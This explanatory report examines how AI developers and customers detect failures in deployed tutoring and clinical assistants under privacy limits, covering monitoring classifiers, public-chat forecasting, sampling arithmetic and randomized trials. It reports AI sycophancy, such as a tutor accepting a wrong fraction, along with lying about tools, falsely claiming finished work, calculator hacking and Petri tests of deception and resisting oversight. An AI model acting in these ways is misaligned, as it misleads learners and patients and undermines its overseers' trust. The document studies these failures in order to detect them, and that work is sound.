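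A short incident report would help without revealing much. The hospital could state which version of the model it used, what it had told the agent to do, what the agent did instead and whether it stopped when told. The developer could then try to reproduce the fault with invented patients. Hospitals would have to agree to this in their contracts, and someone would have to write the reports.

Neither system replaces monitoring the quality of an assistant's replies. Anthropic says EFS looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. An AI tutor that wrongly tells a pupil 2/5 is right would not trigger an alert.

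### Repairs that leave the model's weights alone

Once somebody knows about a fault, the developer or the customer can often repair the product without training the main model.

The quickest fix is usually to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. The tutoring company could tell its tutor to redo the sum whenever a pupil disagrees, and to change its answer only if the result is different. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, instructions alone made GPT-5.4-mini much more accurate when repeatedly challenged, though nearly a fifth of its answers were still wrong.

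A classifier outside the model can check what the model is about to say or do. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) describes checks that consider the latest request, earlier messages and the application's own instructions. Before an agent uses a tool, the application can stop the agent, ask the user to confirm or just record what happened. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar check before the company's personal agents act, along with rules that users set for themselves.

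A classifier can hold back a bad reply, but something else has to write a better one. It may also share the model's blind spots. If the tutor gives in to a fraction $f$ of mistaken protests and the classifier catches a fraction $c$ of those replies, the share that still reaches pupils is:

$$f\,(1-c)$$

Suppose new instructions cut $f$ from 14% to 7%. A classifier that catches 80% of the remaining bad replies ($c = 0.8$) would lower $f$ to 1.4%. But GPT-5.2 missed all of its own sycophantic replies in Kasneci and Kasneci's benchmark. With a judge like that, $c$ would be zero and $f$ would stay at 7%.

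Retrieval means looking up relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. It works best when the model's information is missing or outdated, as when ChatGPT described the wrong earthquake from out-of-date sources. A hospital can use it to supply the current dosing guideline. It would help less with the fractions tutor, which already had the answer, and it can make answers worse if the documents are wrong.

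Routing sends certain conversations to another model, or has the same model reason for longer. This should help with arguments that a model can settle by reasoning, such as the hard logic puzzles on which longer reasoning stopped two models from giving in. It wouldn't have helped in the traffic-light case, where DeepSeek's model had the right answer and agreed with the user anyway. The software also has to recognise which conversations to route, and longer reasoning takes more time and costs more money.

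Rollback restores the previous version. It is the obvious choice when an update caused the fault, and OpenAI returned to the older GPT-4o in about a day. It doesn't fix a fault that the older version shares, and users lose whatever the update improved.

Apart from rollback, these repairs mostly fix one product at a time. If a general model gives in too easily, every company that builds on it has to discover the problem and write its own patch. A patch to a school's product won't protect patients who use a hospital's product built on the same model.

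### Does improving a classifier count as training?

Fitting a safety classifier to new examples usually counts as training in the technical sense, because the classifier is a model and the fitting changes its weights. A clause like the one in Anthropic's school terms, that the company may not "train models" on customer content, would forbid this on a plain reading. There is little doubt in the case of EFS, because Pogorelec reports that nobody uses the conversations to train models or classifiers. OpenAI promises not to use API data to "train or improve" its models unless the customer opts in, and its classifiers are models too. The September school standard does allow this kind of training for specific safety tools.

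Other improvements don't change any weights. Suppose a classifier scores each message for danger from 0 to 1 and raises an alert above 0.9. A reviewer finds that the classifier is missing real emergencies and lowers the threshold to 0.8. A ban on training probably doesn't cover this change, but a ban on improving models might.

If classifiers are not allowed to learn from a hospital's conversations, one trained mostly on consumer conversations might raise many false alarms there, because nurses ask about overdoses and infections all day. The hospital could reduce the false alarms by testing the classifier on invented nursing questions and adjusting the alarm threshold for its own use, if the provider allows this.

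How the company later uses the classifier matters more than the label. If it uses the classifier's scores as a reward in training the assistant, or to choose training examples, customers' conversations will still influence the assistant. Developers do use automatic scores this way, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. To keep monitoring and training apart, a company must record what data each classifier was trained on and keep any classifier trained on protected conversations out of the assistant's training.

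### May an engineer write a test for a failure she has seen?

Suppose an engineer reads the fractions conversation while fixing a bug. She could copy it into a test with the name removed, write a new conversation with a different sum and a different excuse, or add a check to the test plan for whether the tutor gives in when pupils cite their notes.

An ordinary business contract that allows quality checks probably permits the second and third, since neither contains anything the customer wrote. The copy is riskier, because a contract that lets the company check one customer's service may not let it keep that customer's text for later models.

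The school standard is much stricter and probably forbids even the new conversation if it tests a model for general use. The line in the test plan could also be a problem if she saw the conversation through the safety system, because the line is arguably one of the "learnings" that must not pass from that system into other products.

The safest answer is to have a source for the test idea other than users' conversations. Kasneci and Kasneci have published a benchmark in which students appeal to their notes, so any developer can write such tests and cite the paper. Anthropic already runs safety tests that include ambiguous cases and long conversations. But a published source only helps with failures that someone outside the company has already described.

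EFS and PSP leave this problem to the customer, because the developer's staff don't see the failure. An engineer at a bank can write an invented version of the failure and send it to the developer, if her employer agrees. A tutoring company is less able to do this, because it has also made promises to the school.

### Would sycophancy fall under a safety exception?

Safety exceptions usually list kinds of harm, such as self-harm or threats of violence. Sycophancy can contribute to any of these, but it can also lead to something as minor as an arithmetic error, so whether an exception covers a case of sycophancy depends on what the assistant agreed to.

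Accepting 2/5 almost certainly doesn't qualify under the school standard. If the pupil instead told the tutor she had stopped eating lunch to lose weight, and the tutor praised her discipline, the company could make a good case that this is a risk of self-harm and use the conversation to improve a safeguard. In a hospital, an assistant that accepts a nurse's tenfold dosing error could kill someone. The hospital could investigate the incident as part of its own quality work under HIPAA, without needing a safety exception.

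A company has an incentive to broaden what counts as a safety risk. If all sycophancy counted, the company could examine any conversation in which a pupil and the tutor disagreed, and the exception would cover much of ordinary teaching. A narrower test would be whether someone could be seriously harmed by acting on the reply.

Even with that test, it is hard to limit what a model learns to safety. Training the tutor to stand firm about skipped meals could also make it less willing to accept corrections about fractions, because giving in and accepting corrections seem to depend on many of the same parts of a network. A pupil's private disclosure would then have changed the tutor's general teaching, and nobody could easily say whether the company had used the disclosure only for safety. A separate classifier that detects dangerous agreement avoids most of this problem. The company could improve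 the classifier under the exception and train the tutor on conversations that teachers have invented.

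## Which failures stay hidden from developers

A developer that can't read its customers' conversations can study public ones instead. The best-tested substitute is WildChat, the public collection used in several of the training studies described earlier. Researchers gathered its conversations, about a million in all, between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published without identifying details. OpenAI has tested how well these old conversations predict the failures of its recent models.

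### Public chats as a stand-in for private ones

Williams and colleagues picked 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, as in a deployment simulation. They compared the failure rates in these replies with those in real ChatGPT use. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. If a failure occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies, a typical WildChat forecast would be about 244 if too high or 41 if too low, and one from recent conversations would be about 175 or 57.

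That loss is fairly small for data so old, and developers can still use the data to tell common failures from rare ones. WildChat is less useful for choosing between two versions of a model. Predictions based on it correctly identified which of two models would do better only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Companies that build on someone else's model are at a further disadvantage because they usually can't see its private reasoning. A grader needs that reasoning to judge, for example, whether the model knew a claim was false. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

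*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 kinds of failure, so its averages differ from the original paper's. Tests using WildChat conversations revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations were at least a year older than the model. But individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. About 95% fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could correspond to a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

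The forecasts were worst for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six, so a few very large errors probably account for most of the gap. The six include "fabricated facts", the category closest to the flattering tutor.

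WildChat's conversations are also short. About two-thirds of the sample contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. A developer would therefore find few conversations in which a pupil protests three times.

Above all, both studies compared WildChat with consumer chats, so they don't show how well WildChat would predict failures in a school, a hospital or a firm. A school district could find out by running the same graders on its own conversations and publishing only how far off the forecasts were. It would need access to OpenAI's graders, but OpenAI wouldn't need to see the pupils' conversations.

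### Agreement with an invented audit

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. Its multi-turn scenarios are designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or resisting oversight. WildChat mostly contains ordinary requests, so model rankings on the two might easily have differed.

Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. The same model did better under both methods in 53 of the 55 possible pairs, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.973.

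Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the WildChat and Petri rankings agree. The WildChat ranking may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that also governs a model's behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or following instructions poorly, in which case neither ranking would be good evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. They don't know which is right. A third possibility is that newer models do better on most tests, which would make almost any two rankings of old and new models agree.

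Whichever explanation is right, a hospital choosing between models could probably get a similar ranking without using real conversations. But it wouldn't know from the ranking how often the top model will mishandle a nurse's question. Using an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI's products also risks bias, although replacing the judge with an older OpenAI model barely changed the order.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

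Even perfectly representative conversations can miss a failure if there are too few of them. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no example is:

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once, the developer needs about $3/p$ conversations.

One example may not be enough, because an engineer could easily take it for a fluke. The last column of the table shows how many conversations the developer needs for a 95% chance of seeing ten examples.

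| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 1,000 conversations contain none | Needed to see one | Needed to see ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 0.01% | 300 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 6,000 | 31,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 95% | 60,000 | 310,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 99.5% | 600,000 | 3.1 million |

These numbers assume that whoever checks the conversations recognises every failure. A grader that catches only half of them doubles the number needed.

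Rare failures can still affect many people. An AI tutor that holds a million conversations a month and fails in one out of 2,000 will fail 500 times a month. In that time, the developer may have read several thousand conversations without noticing a pattern.

Finding a failure takes far fewer conversations if you know where to look. Suppose the tutor fails in one out of 100 conversations with pupils who switch between English and Spanish, and never fails this way with anyone else. If these pupils account for 5% of conversations, the overall rate is again one in 2,000. A school would need to check only 300 conversations with these pupils to have a 95% chance of finding an example, compared with 6,000 conversations drawn from all pupils.

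Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach to catastrophic failures that might occur once in 10 million conversations. They would sample more heavily where misbehaviour is likely, then adjust the estimated rate to account for the oversampling. This works only if the developer has some idea of where the failure happens. The method also doesn't work if nothing in the old conversations would trigger the failure, for example because the new model can do something that earlier models couldn't.

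### Harms that no single conversation shows

A developer could read every conversation and still miss some harms. If an AI tutor's hints are all correct but each comes slightly too early, pupils may finish more problems yet remember less at the end of term, without a mistake appearing in any transcript.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. A developer that counted solved problems would have preferred the unrestricted version.

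To detect such harms, researchers need to compare similar students with and without the assistant. Three large trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's trial of Guided Learning, a teaching feature in Gemini. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy with its tutor Khanmigo in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a University of Maryland trial of a study assistant built on GPT-4o.

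| Trial | Students | What researchers assigned at random | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools, over eight weeks | Whether a maths class used Gemini | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 middle schools, over two years | Which grades in each school used Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Maths scores up 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year |
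| Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors, over one semester | Which instructors' classes got the assistant | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 would move that student from the 50th to about the 36th.

In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers planned the lessons and aimed to use Gemini in about half of them. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 24 groups with Gemini and 24 without. Google analysed more than 113,000 interactions from the trial. Pupils were trying to understand the material in 91.4% of conversations, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2% of cases.

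Those encouraging percentages could have looked just as good if the pupils had learned nothing. Google had to compare test scores to find that pupils who began with stronger maths gained most. Google was testing its own product, though it registered its plans in advance and worked with outside partners.

In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low compared 28 grades that used Khanmigo with 25 that kept their usual remedial lessons. The gains were close to what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Pupils mostly ignored the tutor. The median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

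A sample of transcripts can't reveal this problem because it contains only conversations that took place. Khan Academy's next-item correctness measure has the same weakness, since it counts only students who use the tutor. Developers could detect the problem by counting messages per student, without reading any conversations. But according to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy's leaders didn't acknowledge until three years after the launch that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most students. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat open by default, and the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

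Next-item correctness also may not measure lasting learning. In a smaller experiment in the same district, AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the benefit was small and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

**Maryland.** This trial has the most alarming result and the weakest explanation for it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who could use the assistant ever did, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, a less certain result than the 0.37. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by:

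$$\frac{0.29}{0.15} \approx 1.9 \text{ standard deviations}$$

That would take an average student to the bottom 3%, which isn't believable for a tool that many students opened only once. Merely having the assistant may have changed how instructors taught or how students studied. Liu and colleagues found that students' recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The difference may also be partly due to chance. Only 15 instructors had the assistant and 15 didn't (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*), so a few strict markers could shift the average.

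The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university. If the difference is real, it is a harm that a developer reading individual chats would miss. But the university's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university has delayed making the assistant available to everyone.

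The Maryland result is also weak evidence about assistants that tutor, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which covered 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and mathematics classes, reports a better outcome from letting instructors design AI tools for their own courses.

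Comparing pupils by how much they use a tutor is a poor substitute for a trial. Barshay describes an Arizona study in which pupils who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The pupils who used it more may already have been keener on maths, which could explain the difference.

None of these trials required training a model on students' conversations. A school can assign classes at random, give everyone the same test and tell the developer only the average difference. The obstacles are time and money, and the developer may have replaced the model before a trial ends. The Maryland students used GPT-4o in late 2025, when newer models were already available.

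### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Clinical harms can be equally hard to see in individual records. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the assistant AI Consult in 16 clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, where red means the clinician may be about to make a serious mistake. Michigan Public (2026) reports that AI Consult used GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to current models.

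The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients without a doctor present, to work with or without the assistant, AI Consult, between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients. Independent experts who reviewed a sample of the records were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had it.

Patients did about equally well whether or not their officer had the assistant. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had it and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the assistant, but the difference could be due to chance. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

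So a hospital that judged AI Consult only by its records might expect more benefit than patients received. The trial may also have been too small to detect a real benefit. Researchers would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6%, and more if patients of the same officer tended to have similar outcomes. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) says that detecting modest effects on outcomes such as hospitalisation and death could require more than 100,000 patients.

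One result suggests how a harm could stay hidden. Officers with AI Consult classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, while officers without it classified 54%. Researchers can see this difference only by comparing two large groups, because in an individual record, a patient whose risk the officer overlooked looks the same as one who isn't at risk.

The difference may not be a real harm, since it was one of nine comparisons of how officers handled particular conditions. If the assistant had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one looked this striking. Few of the at-risk patients in either group were tested for diabetes, and officers in both groups started treatment about equally often for those who were diagnosed.

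### Audits by customers

Customers can read their own conversations even when a privacy promise prevents the developer from doing so, and they often find practical faults quickly. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda did this while developing AI Consult.

An early design checked the notes only when the patient moved on to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In another version, dismissing one red alert triggered a new check of unfinished notes, which produced more inappropriate alerts. Penda's staff found both problems in testing, and engineers fixed them without retraining the model.

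Penda found it harder to rule out rare unsafe advice. Its quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. By the $3/p$ rule, finding none in 100 cases rules out only failure rates above about 3%. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so a 3% rate could mean 30 pieces of unsafe advice daily.

The later trial shows why a larger audit is worth having. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the assistant's red alerts. The experts judged 11 unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. This audit covered a newer version and only red alerts, so it isn't directly comparable to the first. But if the earlier version had also given unsafe advice in 1.1% of cases, a sample of 100 would have had a 33% chance of containing none.

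Customers would be much more likely to find rare failures if they pooled their results. A district that reads 100 conversations has only about a 5% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 2,000. If 60 districts each read 100, the chance that at least one sees it is 95%. They would have to use the same marking scheme and send their findings to the same place, but each district could keep its own transcripts.

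Customers tend to check what they already worry about, so a school might look carefully for bad language and never check whether its AI tutor gives in to students.

### Reports from users and duties to monitor

Incident reports cost less than audits, but they depend on someone noticing a failure and bothering to report it. If $N$ failures occur, users notice a share $a$ of them and report a share $b$ of those they notice, the developer receives:

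$$\text{reports} = N \times a \times b$$

If an assistant fails 500 times a month, and users notice 10% of the failures and report 2% of the ones they notice, the developer gets one report a month. It would get none about the fractions conversation, because the pupil thought the tutor was right. A user whose spreadsheet has just disappeared would be much more likely to report it.

People also report less as they get used to a tool. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant that a European university hospital runs on its own computers. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it. After the hospital opened it to all staff, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations over five months, but feedback fell compared with the pilot. Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring as well as user feedback.

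That hospital uses Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. When such a model runs entirely on a hospital's own computers, its developer may not receive any conversations, so it may never learn of a fault the hospital doesn't report.

Reports reveal harmful actions more reliably than missed opportunities. Penda's patient safety reports contained no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. In the later trial, independent reviewers found no causal link between the assistant and any of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths. These findings are good evidence against obvious dangers, but it would be very hard to trace one patient's late diagnosis of diabetes to an alert that never appeared.

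A legal duty can make developers look for failures instead of waiting to hear about them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to report serious incidents. High-risk uses include evaluating what students have learned, so the Act could cover some AI tutors. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

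The Act allows the data to come from customers, so a school whose contract stops the developer from using conversations could still send error rates or a description of a fault. But the duty to report incidents concerns serious events, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, and would never be triggered by a class learning fractions a little less well each term.

The September 2026 school standard's duty to publish known failure modes covers only failures that somebody has found. The independent equity study that the standard also requires could uncover others, particularly if the researchers measure what pupils learn as well as what the tutor writes.

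### Failures likely to be found, found late or missed

The table gives a rough judgement of what would happen to different failures if the developer couldn't use its customers' conversations. It assumes that the developer is competent and tests with invented and public conversations, and that customers do some checking of their own.

| Failure | Likely outcome | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
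| A tutor accepts a wrong answer when a pupil cites her notes | Found | Teachers' tests and published benchmarks |
| A fairly common fault in ordinary chat, such as calculator hacking | Found | Replaying public conversations |
| Alerts interrupt clinicians too often or arrive too late | Found | Customers' own staff |
| Pupils ignore the tutor | Found late | Counts of how often each pupil uses it |
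| An agent makes an error that each customer sees only occasionally | Found late | Incident reports collected from many customers |
| A tutor fails mainly with a small group of pupils | Found late, if schools look | Audits of that group's conversations |
| A rare bad reply pleases the user | Probably missed | A very large sample of real conversations, checked for that fault |
| Pupils solve more exercises but learn less | Missed without a trial | Later tests of pupils with and without the tutor |
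| Clinicians overlook a risk slightly more often | Missed without a trial | Comparing patients' records with those of a control group |

A no-training rule makes little difference to the harms in the last two rows. A developer with every transcript would also miss them, and a trial to look for them would not require training on any of the conversations. More access to conversations would not have solved Khan Academy's problem either, because the company already had records showing that pupils ignored its tutor.

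The rules matter more for occasional agent errors and for failures with small groups of pupils. A developer that could search all its customers' conversations might find these errors and failures within days, whereas finding them through pooled reports and audits could take months. The developer would need permission to search the conversations, but not to train on them.

Rare failures that please the user are the hardest to find without real conversations. Suppose one pupil in 20,000 tells her AI fractions tutor that she's frightened to go home, and the tutor assures her that everything will be fine. She feels better, so she doesn't complain, and no teacher thought to include a remark like hers in the tests. A developer would need about 60,000 conversations for a 95% chance of having one like hers, and whoever checked them would have to recognise the comforting reply as a failure.
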